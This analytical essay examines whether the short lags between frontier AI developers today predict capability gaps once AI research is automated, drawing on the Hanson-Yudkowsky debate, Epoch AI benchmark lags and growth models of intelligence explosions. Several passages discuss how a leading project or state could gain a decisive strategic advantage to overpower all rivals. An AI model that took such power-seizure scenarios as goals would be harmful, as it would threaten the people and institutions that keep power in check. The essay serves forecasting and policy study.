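# Whether the closeness of AI developers today predicts the gaps after AI research is automated

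## The question and the terms it needs

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI systems, and the followers are only weeks to months behind the leader. All of them use their own systems to help build the next ones. If AI systems come to do most or all AI research, progress could speed up a great deal, and forecasters disagree about how the gaps between the companies would then change.

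Some people expect AI developers to stay close together after AI research is automated. They think the developers would speed up more or less together and ideas would keep leaking between them, so a developer that was two months ahead before automation would be about two months ahead afterwards. Others start from the same two-month gap but expect one developer to become far more capable than the rest. They argue that AI systems that do research also produce better AI researchers, so the developer that gets them first starts compounding its progress first. Both groups can agree on every fact about the present. Some of their disagreement reflects real uncertainty about how AI research works, but a surprising amount comes from using the word "lead" for two different quantities.

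### Time leads and capability gaps

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo illustrated both with a pair of identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The time between them stays at three seconds, but the distance grows from thirty metres at ten metres a second to ninety metres at thirty metres a second.

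A *time lead* is how long, in calendar time, the follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The same quantity is the follower's *lag*. A *capability gap* is the difference in what two developers' best systems can do at the same moment.

Measuring the gap between developers requires a unit. Kokotajlo counts ideas, so a project with 100 private ideas is 90 ahead of a rival with 10. Other possible units are benchmark points and the length of the jobs a system can finish. The choice of measure can determine whether the gap appears to grow. Suppose the leader's system can finish jobs that take a person eight hours, and the follower's can finish jobs that take four. The gap is four hours, or a factor of two. If both figures later double, the gap grows to eight hours but is still a factor of two.

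Time leads need no such choice, but they can be measured only after the follower reaches the leader's earlier level. A measured time lead therefore describes a past period and depends on how fast the follower was progressing then.

### Automated research and the intelligence explosion

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. It defines AI R&D as any scientific or engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, and "automated AI R&D" as any use of AI that speeds this work up. This definition already covers a researcher using a coding assistant. The narrower term *automated AI research* means the research and engineering that AI systems do themselves. Under *full automation*, they do all of it without people, including writing code,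 monitoring experiments, and the work that senior scientists now keep for themselves, such as choosing what to work on and deciding which experiments get computing power.

The idea that automated AI research could lead to runaway progress goes back at least to 1964, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote about a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he reasoned, the machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes this argument at the start of a 2013 technical report.

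*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an *intelligence explosion* as an acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. An intelligence explosion is *software-driven* if better software alone produces it. This kind has its own label because a developer can put an improved system to work on research almost at once, while better chips have to wait for factories and construction, which take years.

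Full automation does not necessarily lead to an explosion. Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI systems take over more and more of the research, but each round of work yields too little to drive the next, so capabilities level off fairly early. Their participants disagreed about whether acceleration or a plateau is more likely. Chan and colleagues think a software-driven explosion is possible but call the evidence for it preliminary and mixed.

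### One project or many

In late 2008, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in blog posts about whether a single AI project could pull far ahead of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson thought this very unlikely. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects those posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly.

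Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist considering an odd business plan. A firm called UberTool has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, repeat the process until its costs are far below everyone else's, and then take over most industries. Hanson pointed out that Douglas Engelbart had tried something similar. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this. The team showed the public its first computer mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but it did not take over any industry and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and no small team has them all.

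Yudkowsky replied that AI would close a feedback loop that Engelbart's tools had left open. People still did the thinking in Engelbart's laboratory, whereas an AI that redesigns AI improves the system doing the redesign. He compared the change to the difference between collecting a bond's regular payments and reinvesting them. Hanson answered that economies are full of such loops and that they rarely cause explosive growth. He gave the examples that more people have more ideas, and that better transport allows more specialised industries, including those that improve transport.

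Hanson, the leading sceptic, listed factors that affect how far the best firm in an industry gets ahead of the rest. Large differences in resources widen the gap, as do past wins that help a firm win again. Leaks narrow it, because rivals copy whoever is best. His forecast for the next great jump in growth depended on how easily knowledge spreads. He expected the jump to be worldwide rather than local to one project, unless new barriers to sharing information turned out to be more like the barrier between humans and chimpanzees than like those of the farming and industrial eras.

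Hanson's second argument has held up less well. In notes of a conversation with him, Open Philanthropy (2016) recorded his view that intelligence probably divides up the way industries do. He argued that Google's software gave it a large edge in its own business but a small one relative to the world economy, and that an insight in one area of AI would likewise not carry over to all the others. A single general-purpose model now works across many of those areas.

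The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the one-project view its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a post for an online reading group on the book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times more productive would still account for only a modest fraction of world output. But he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could put one actor decisively ahead, especially if the changes took the world by surprise. Budgets have grown since then. Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

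Christiano later became the main advocate of the gradual view. In his 2018 essay "Takeoff Speeds" he argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will have a slightly worse one, which will already have transformed the world. Yudkowsky replies to this almost line by line in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepts that there will be precursors but denies that they must have much effect. He argues that a system with 19 of the 20 crucial insights need not have 95% of the effect, or even 10%, just as chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but no space programme.

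This argument about earlier and later systems also applies to rival developers. A developer slightly behind the leader has, more or less by definition, a slightly worse AI. If Christiano is right about what slightly worse systems can do, the runner-up is nearly as powerful as the leader, but if Yudkowsky is right, the runner-up may not have crossed a key threshold and may have very little power. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of personal notes, offers a guess at how Christiano would describe the rivals' position. They could fight back to some extent with systems almost as good, and would soon reach the leader's current level, though the leader would have advanced by then. This guess includes a short time lead but doesn't specify how much more capable the leader would have become.

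Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued against the many-projects view. As he kept hearing it, this view holds that growth spreads over many projects through trade and theft, so there will always be other projects only slightly less powerful than the leader. By January 2021, he had withdrawn a key step of his argument. Neither side was as certain as the labels suggest. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute, Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

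### When a gap is decisive

The winner might gain what Bostrom calls a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals if it chose to. Kokotajlo points out that a holder might be too cautious or too decent to try, or might try and fail through bad luck.

A large capability gap does not necessarily give the leader a decisive advantage. According to the EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, how much capability is enough depends on the holder's situation. A technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and ruling rivals may take far more power than destroying them.

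The obvious test is the atomic bomb, which the United States had about four years before the Soviet Union did. One commenter in the reading group on Bostrom's book thought this lead might have been enough for world domination. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a large part of its territory and army and most of its industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it. Grace added that even if the United States could have achieved domination, a small group inside the country would have found it hard. Grace's point is relevant to AI companies, which operate within states that have armies and police.

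Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, for instance in cyber operations. How large a lead must be to be decisive depends on what the AI systems can do and what defences rivals have.

### Three claims in one sentence

Someone who says that the AI race will stay close may be making any of three claims. The first is that leads are short now. The second is that leads will still be short, measured in months, after AI systems take over the research. The third and strongest is that capability gaps will stay small, so that no developer's systems can do much that the others' cannot.

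Evidence for one of these is not necessarily evidence for the others, though people often treat it that way. Short leads today do not guarantee short leads later, since the things that keep rivals close might not survive automation. Even leads that stay short permanently, measured in months, do not guarantee small gaps. The example of the cars on the ramp suggests why. A long lead can also accompany a small gap. In a traffic jam, it can take a minute to cover three car lengths, and if AI progress became very slow, a follower might need a year to close a gap that few users would notice.

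A government that wants to know how soon a second developer will have some dangerous capability needs an estimate of the time lead. To judge whether one developer could overpower the others, it needs to know the gap in capability, and a lead given in months is of little use for this without an estimate of how much progress developers make in a month.

### What the outcome depends on

Four things do most of the work: acceleration, compute, diffusion and the starting lead.

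Acceleration determines how much progress developers make in a month. A lead of a few weeks may amount to a lot of progress if automated research keeps speeding up, but even a lead of many months may amount to little if each improvement is harder to find than the last and more AI labour cannot make up for it. Toner and colleagues found that new data may not settle in advance which will happen, because optimists and sceptics about acceleration can each readily explain results that go against them.

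Compute is the supply of computing hardware. Once AI research is automated, developers need it both to run experiments and to run the AI systems that do the research. A shortage could slow the whole field and keep gaps small. But developers own different amounts of compute, and those with more can run more AI researchers. A follower with a large enough advantage in compute might overtake the leader.

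*Diffusion* is the spread of a developer's methods and results to its rivals by any route, such as publication, departing staff, theft, or study of a released product. Hanson calls this "leaks", and Chan and colleagues list it among the things that could preserve checks on power. Some of these routes may narrow. Toner and colleagues expect that a company may keep its best model to itself for longer if the model gives it an edge in research.

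The other three act on the starting lead. If two developers had equal compute and reached full automation on the same day with equally good systems, acceleration alone would not open a gap between them, however fast it was. The relevant lead is the one on the day the acceleration begins, which may differ in size from today's and may even belong to a different company. Nobody can measure it yet, and the nearest evidence is how far apart the developers are now.

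## How close the developers are now

Analysts measure how far one developer trails another by putting both developers' models on a common scale and finding when the leader first reached the follower's current score. The time since that date is the follower's lag. Estimates for 2026 range from a few weeks to about ten months, depending on the follower, the tests included in the scale and how the analyst matches the models.

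### Two scales

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average of scores would mislead, because few benchmarks cover every model and some are much harder than others. As the blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the ECI gives each model a single number for its capability, C. It gives each benchmark a difficulty D, the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise around that point. The predicted score is 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))), and Epoch AI picks the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once.

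Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is one point in a little under four weeks.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a simpler scale, the Intelligence Index, which runs from 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists ten tests in version 4.3.2 of the index, including coding, business workflows and scientific questions. The firm itself chooses how much weight each test gets. In July 2026, scaling01 found that short coding problems and tasks where a model works through many steps alone made up 58% of the total weight, so the index is a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

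### Matching the models

Two models rarely get the same score, so an analyst estimating a lag has to choose which model to match. scaling01 did this for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 scored above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and below Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old. Matching it to one or the other gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI, a preliminary score put it between OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from February and GPT-5.4 Pro from March, which gives a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months.

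The alternative is to fit one smooth line to the leading US models and another to the leading Chinese ones, then measure the time between the two lines. This gave 2.9 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 6.1 months on the ECI. Estimates of how far China was behind on the same day therefore ranged from five weeks to six months, depending on the scale and the method.

Much of the difference between the methods comes from timing. A follower appears closest to the leader on the day it releases a model, then falls further behind every day until its next release. A trend line averages over this, so it better shows how close developers usually are. But it is slow to reflect a real change of pace, and a single model can change its slope. Anthropic's ECI line rises by 25 points a year with one restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, and by 18 without it. If the national trend lines are extended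 into the future, Chinese models overtake US ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never catch up on the ECI.

All these lags measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The current time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, so it can only be forecast. scaling01 estimated that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, would score about 161 on the ECI, and that Chinese models would reach 161 in March 2027 if their trend held. That would be 11 months after the announcement, compared with a backward-looking lag of six months.

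Backward-looking lags also miss a sudden jump by the leader. Adding Mythos Preview to the data left Kimi K3's nearest-model lag unchanged, because Kimi K3 scored far below it. If one developer began to pull away, its rivals' measured lags would look normal until those rivals reached the level at which it had sped up. The gap in points, by contrast, would widen as soon as someone scored the new model.

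### The leading US companies

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place had changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

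These figures count models, and a company can replace its own model in first place, so seven weeks is not the lag between companies. A company can also stay close for years without leading. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, with 161 points to GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. ProPakistani reported that Anthropic had last led with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024.

Anthropic had been only slightly behind for at least part of that time. On 5 February 2026, it released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. The two models are 0.6 points apart in the scores Epoch AI published that spring. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out two weeks later and scored about a point higher. Meta's Muse Spark came out in April and roughly matched Opus 4.6, which put Meta about two months behind. All four models are within two points of each other, and the 90% confidence interval around each score is more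 than ten points wide.

The leading models were still close in the autumn. Epoch AI's *Jaeho Lee*, a page of that researcher's findings, lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 on 16 September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Two points equal about seven weeks of progress at the usual pace. A week earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53 on its own index.

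Ranking first does not mean much. Epoch AI refits every score as new results come in, so the scores of old models change too. OpenAI's o3 scored 144 in the October 2025 data and 147 in the May 2026 data, a bigger change than GPT-6 Astra's lead in September. The order also depends on the subject. GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering tests, and software engineering is a larger part of building AI than mathematics is.

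### Open-weight and Chinese developers

Most published lags are for developers further behind the leader. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The leading US models are closed, so customers can use them only through a service the developer controls.

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 ECI points. The gap sometimes disappeared, as when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini. For January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points. The longer lag is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate, and Epoch AI changed its method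 between the two estimates.

In the newer method, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test for significance, it refits the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores and counts the open model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the refits. This test favors the open model. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose from four months to six. A rough calculation also gives a longer lag, since a gap of 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

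Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed US models by an average of seven months from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The 14-month gap came at the start of that period, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024.

Chinese models lag by seven months and open-weight models by three or four, although the two groups are now mostly the same models. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI used a stricter rule for the Chinese comparison, counting two models as level only if they were within one point. Llama, an American open model, probably explains the rest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of individual benchmarks, found that Chinese open models had a notably longer lag than open models as a whole until Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, and nearly the same lag from then on. American open models had therefore been reducing the average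 lag in the earlier period.

The latest Chinese flagship model shows how quickly developers' relative positions can change. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, on 23 October 2026 (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot has since posted the weights. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*.

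By 4 December the top closed models were 11 to 12 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap had been three points six weeks earlier. The same article says that Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a proprietary US model within 93 days. A developer can therefore be about three months behind one closed model and still face a large gap to the newest ones.

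Scores on this index do not compare well across seasons. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) scored the best open-weight models at 54, six points behind GPT-5.5 at 60. GPT-6 Astra, a newer and stronger model, scored 53 in September, so the tests must have become harder. The jump from three points to 11 or 12 is large enough to matter, but a gradual change of a point or two between versions would mean very little.

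### What the scores miss

Developers can train their models to score highly on well-known benchmarks. If followers do this more than leaders, they will look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* checks for this by comparing nine benchmarks whose questions are public with eight whose questions are private.

The method is to mark a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measure the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model crossing it. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, crossed the same ones 4.3 months later. In 2026, open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The lag on both kinds of benchmark was shortest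 around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

The lag measured on private benchmarks may be overstated. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, which sometimes run them badly. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and the questions in another private benchmark pass through closed developers' own services during testing. All three issues would lengthen the measured lag. Even so, Epoch AI warns that its own four-month estimate may be too short, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

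Saturated tests can hide a gap as well. Once the leader answers nearly every question, a follower can match the leader's score no matter how much better the leader has become. The ECI limits this problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is, but it still needs results from hard tests. Kimi K3 matched the US leaders on many coding tasks, but scaling01 reports that it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The lag is also longer in hacking ability, where Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind.

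### Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders can test only the models they have access to. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not in its final version. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it did not release it to the public but gave access to partner organisations in Project Glasswing, which used it to find and fix software flaws. The public got Claude Fable 5, probably a smaller model derived from Mythos, on 9 June. Anthropic therefore spent three and a half months using a better model than any it sold to the public.

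That head start may have had practical effects. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos.

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the ECI, which includes internal tests. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's graph that Opus 4.6 scored about 153 and Mythos about 161. Anthropic announced the two models two months apart. At the earlier pace of about 15.5 points a year, the same gain would have taken roughly six months. Anthropic calculated that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 or 4.3, depending on which earlier model it took as the start of the new trend. Such a wide range is to be expected when the trend depends so heavily on one model. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos, was back on the old trend.

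On the public ECI the lead looks smaller. scaling01 estimates a score of 161 for Mythos, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. That is about three points above GPT-5.4 Pro, the best public model on the day of the announcement, or a little under three months of normal progress. The lead was also short-lived, because 16 days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about 159, inside the interval for Mythos.

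OpenAI had presumably been using GPT-5.5 Pro internally before then, so unreleased models could make the true lag between the two companies longer or shorter than the public one. For open-weight developers, though, Epoch AI expects its estimates to understate the lag, because the leading closed companies do not always release their best models.

The difficulty continued after the release of Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that nobody could independently evaluate another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, because the company kept it from general release. Fable 5's safeguards passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, this happened on about 8% of the tasks, so its score could partly reflect the weaker model.

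### A record of human-led research

Anthropic interviewed the people who worked on Mythos Preview and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without much help from AI. It gave external reviewers more detail that it has not published, so the public cannot check this conclusion. If Anthropic is right, even the largest recent jump by a leading developer came from research done mostly by people.

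Broadly, the whole record comes from a period when people still did most of the research or directed the AI systems that helped with it. The ECI comparisons begin in 2023, so the lags they measure all come from this period, including GPT-4's year at the top, the seven-week turnovers since and Moonshot's pursuit of the US leaders.

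## How a short time lead can become a large capability gap

Suppose two companies automate their research, and the follower reaches every capability level exactly three months after the leader. A few lines of algebra show how large the gap between their systems becomes.

### The gap equals the leader's recent growth

Let A(t) be the leader's capability at time t, on a scale where it makes sense to call one system twice as capable as another. That is a big assumption, but one such scale is the number of equally good AI researchers a company could run on a fixed set of chips. If the follower repeats the leader's path with a delay of T, its capability at time t is A(t − T). The logarithm of the ratio between them is

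ln [A(t) / A(t − T)] = ln A(t) − ln A(t − T).

The right-hand side is the leader's growth over the last T, in log units (one log unit is a factor of e, or about 2.7). So the follower is behind by however much the leader has grown since the leader was at the follower's current level. If the leader grows at a steady g log units a year, the ratio is e^(gT).

If the follower is three months behind and both companies' capabilities grow by one log unit a year, the leader's system is e^0.25, or about 1.28, times as capable as the follower's. If both grow by ten log units a year, the same three-month lag makes the leader's system e^2.5, or about 12, times as capable.

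Suppose the follower reaches each capability level three months after the leader. Faster growth makes the ratio between their capabilities larger, but the ratio stays constant while growth is steadily exponential. It rises only when the leader's percentage growth rate is higher than it was three months earlier, and it falls when that rate is lower.

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) derives the same result for rich and poor countries. It compares two versions of a developing economy, one that gets a growth boost from AI immediately and one that gets it ten years later. In the central scenario, the boost builds up over 15 years until it adds 16 percentage points to annual growth. The gap widens for 25 years, because the delayed economy needs ten more years to get the full boost. By then, income is almost five times as high without the delay (e^1.6), and the gap never closes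 in the model. The same timing would apply to companies. If the leader took a year to reach its new pace and its rival was three months behind, the gap would widen for 15 months and then stop widening.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow when the change is sudden. Suppose a company that is three months ahead automates its research and starts to progress ten times as fast, and its rival does the same three months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old pace, and the rival is only where the leader was when it automated. Both companies then move at the new pace, so the gap stays the same size, although the rival now needs only three months to cover it. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, the blog post that goes with Latham-Proença's note, compares this to Tour de France cyclists, who spread out when they reach a downhill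 stretch.

Thirty months of AI progress at the recent pace adds 35 points on the ECI, almost the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra. Two companies only three months apart could have systems that differ by that much.

The time lead stays at three months in this example only because the rival automates on schedule. If the rival never automated, it would need 30 months to reach the level the leader had on that day, and by then the leader would be far beyond that level.

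The lag and the growth rate enter the formula only as a product, so halving the lag cancels out a doubling of the growth rate. A short lead is therefore some protection against a large gap. At ten log units a year, a seven-week lead like OpenAI's in September 2026 gives a ratio of 3.8, a three-month lead gives 12, and a nine-month lead gives about 1,800. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo helped write in 2025, the rivals are three to nine months behind a fictional leading company. At this growth rate, the ratio at the top of that range is about 150 times the ratio at the bottom.

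### When progress feeds on itself

Growth at a constant ten log units a year is only an illustration. If AI systems do the research, the pace will probably change as the systems improve, and the direction of the change decides what happens to the gap. A common way to model this is the equation

dA/dt = kA^p,

where k sets the overall pace and p, the growth exponent, describes how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how it behaves. When p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed of progress, and growth is exponential. When p is between 0 and 1, doubling A less than doubles the speed. When p is above 1, doubling A more than doubles it, and growth outruns every exponential.

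In this equation, a company's rate of progress depends only on how capable its systems are. If k is the same for both companies, a follower that reaches the leader's old level will therefore progress from there just as the leader did. The time lead stays fixed in all three cases, which differ only in how the ratio changes over time.

When p is 1, the ratio stays at e^(kT). When p is below 1, capability grows as a power of time (quadratically if p = 0.5), and the ratio is (s/(s − T))^(1/(1 − p)), where s is the time since the leader's curve would have started from zero. This ratio shrinks towards 1 as s grows.

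With p above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, the model's blow-up. Before that date, A is proportional to (time left)^(−1/(p − 1)). The follower, running T behind, always has T longer to go than the leader. Dividing one capability by the other gives

ratio = (1 + T/τ)^(1/(p − 1)),

where τ is the time left before the leader's blow-up.

The table shows the ratio between a leader and a rival three months behind it. In every row, the leader starts out growing at one log unit a year. For p = 1.5, the start is therefore exactly two years before the blow-up, and the other two columns are six months and one month before it.

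| Growth exponent p | At the start | 18 months later | 23 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.16 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| 1.5 | 1.27 | 2.25 | 16 |

The first column shows that the three worlds start with almost identical gaps, and the one that later reaches a 16-fold gap starts with the smallest. This makes it hard to forecast later gaps from present ones, since no benchmark could distinguish a ratio of 1.27 from one of 1.31. A forecaster would have to know how the growth rate will change, which depends on how much further progress each improvement in AI research makes possible.

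Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to national economies. In its example, the US economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, and would stay eight times as large if both grew at the same exponential rate. Forethought then puts both countries on a curve with p = 2, where the smaller economy is at an earlier point on the same path. If the United States had ten years left before its blow-up, Britain would have 80, which puts it 70 years behind. Once the United States had one year left, Britain would have 71, and the US economy would be 71 times as large.

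The very end of such a curve is not a literal forecast. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes capability would really become infinite. He treats the predicted infinity as physicists often treat infinities in their models, as a sign that something the equation leaves out must take over before that date. The ratio of 16 is therefore much less reliable than the 2.25, since it requires the equation to hold until a month before the date by which it must fail.

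The gap can widen even if growth never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord gives the example of dA/dt = A log(A), in which growth keeps accelerating forever. This might apply if each AI researcher contributes a little more when there are more of them to learn from. Suppose the leader's growth rate starts at one natural log unit a year and doubles every year. A rival three months behind on the same path would trail by a factor of 1.26 at the start, 2.5 after two years and 39 after four.

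A single tenfold speed-up widens the gap until the follower achieves the same speed-up, even if growth does not accelerate further. Ord points out that such a speed-up would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year, and he expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

He also sketches a path he finds plausible, in which growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, continues at a fast steady rate, and then levels off near some limit. For two companies on that path, the ratio would rise, hold steady, and finally fall back towards 1 as the follower caught up. Catching up may not undo what the leader did while it was ahead. Forethought gives the example of a country that uses a temporary lead to claim the solar system's energy, which would leave it with most of the resources even after others had matched its technology.

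### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a short lead could give one AI project overwhelming power, though he later took back part of his reasoning. He accepted, for the sake of argument, a slogan he had heard from Paul Christiano, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He put the chance that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage under those conditions at 30% or more, whereas many people took the slogan to mean that no single project could get far ahead.

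He argued from military history that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest nation could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a warplane fighting planes 30 years older could shoot down as many as it had ammunition for. No nation ever got 30 years ahead of all the others. But if progress became 10 times faster, a three-year lead would be equivalent to a 30-year one, and if it became 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be. Technology companies often have leads in this range.

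The lead also had to last. Kokotajlo imagined projects that make discoveries and either publish them or keep them private. Every project can use the public discoveries plus its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries can therefore draw on the most discoveries overall, so it makes new ones a little faster and moves further ahead of the second-best project. It can do this even though the rest of the world combined discovers far more.

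He gave two reasons why the leader could keep its secrets for long enough. First, leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster, because they would still depend on human people and institutions. The Soviet Union built an atomic bomb four years after the United States, even though it had spies in the Manhattan Project. Second, investors would not become 10 to 100 times more impatient for revenue, so the leader would not have to sell its best ideas. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had never made a profit at the time.

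In Kokotajlo's illustration, the leader starts a year ahead and the lead then narrows to six months. He compared this to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but his own multiplier gives 5 to 50 years. The mistake doesn't refute his argument, but the corrected low end is well short of the 30 years he thought would be enough.

His January 2021 review, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, withdraws the claim that the lead would probably last. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in clock time. In his model, the leader's lead in ideas grows as it accumulates private ideas. But if everyone is innovating ten times faster, a company needs ten times as many private ideas to be the same number of years ahead. So even if all ideas are kept private, the leader's lead in time doesn't grow with its lead in ideas.

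The leader's time lead shrinks further when some ideas are public. Kokotajlo supposed that the leading project finds 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public discoveries. He compared this to a strong wind that pushes both cars and provides 90% of the front car's acceleration. The distance between the cars would then grow only slightly, while the time between them would shrink dramatically.

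A lead can grow in ideas while shrinking in time, as an invented example shows. The leader starts 30 ideas ahead, and both projects gain about ten ideas a month, so the lead is three months. Progress then becomes ten times faster. Each month, both projects gain the same 90 public ideas, while the leader finds ten more of its own and the follower finds nine. After a year, the leader is 42 ideas ahead, a 40% larger lead. But the follower now gains 99 ideas a month and needs only 13 days to gain 42, so the lead in time has shrunk from three months to 13 days.

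Kokotajlo concluded that leads shorten automatically as general progress speeds up. If the leader produces only a small part of that progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout the acceleration is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been during the twentieth century.

A reader of the review asked whether the ability to overpower everyone else would depend on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time. Kokotajlo answered, "Maybe." He called his model "a bit janky" because it made power depend on clock time but also shortened the time needed as progress sped up. He thought a version that tied power directly to ideas would probably be better.

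I think that reply points to the right version. 

If overpowering the world takes 30 years of progress at the old pace, then three years at ten times that pace would also be enough, because both periods produce the same number of ideas. A shorter lead in calendar time therefore does not by itself hurt the leader. In the invented example, the 13-day lead at the end contains more ideas than the three-month lead at the beginning. But the small growth in that lead, from 30 ideas to 42, holds the leader back. Without the shared discoveries, a three-month lead at the new pace would contain 300 ideas.

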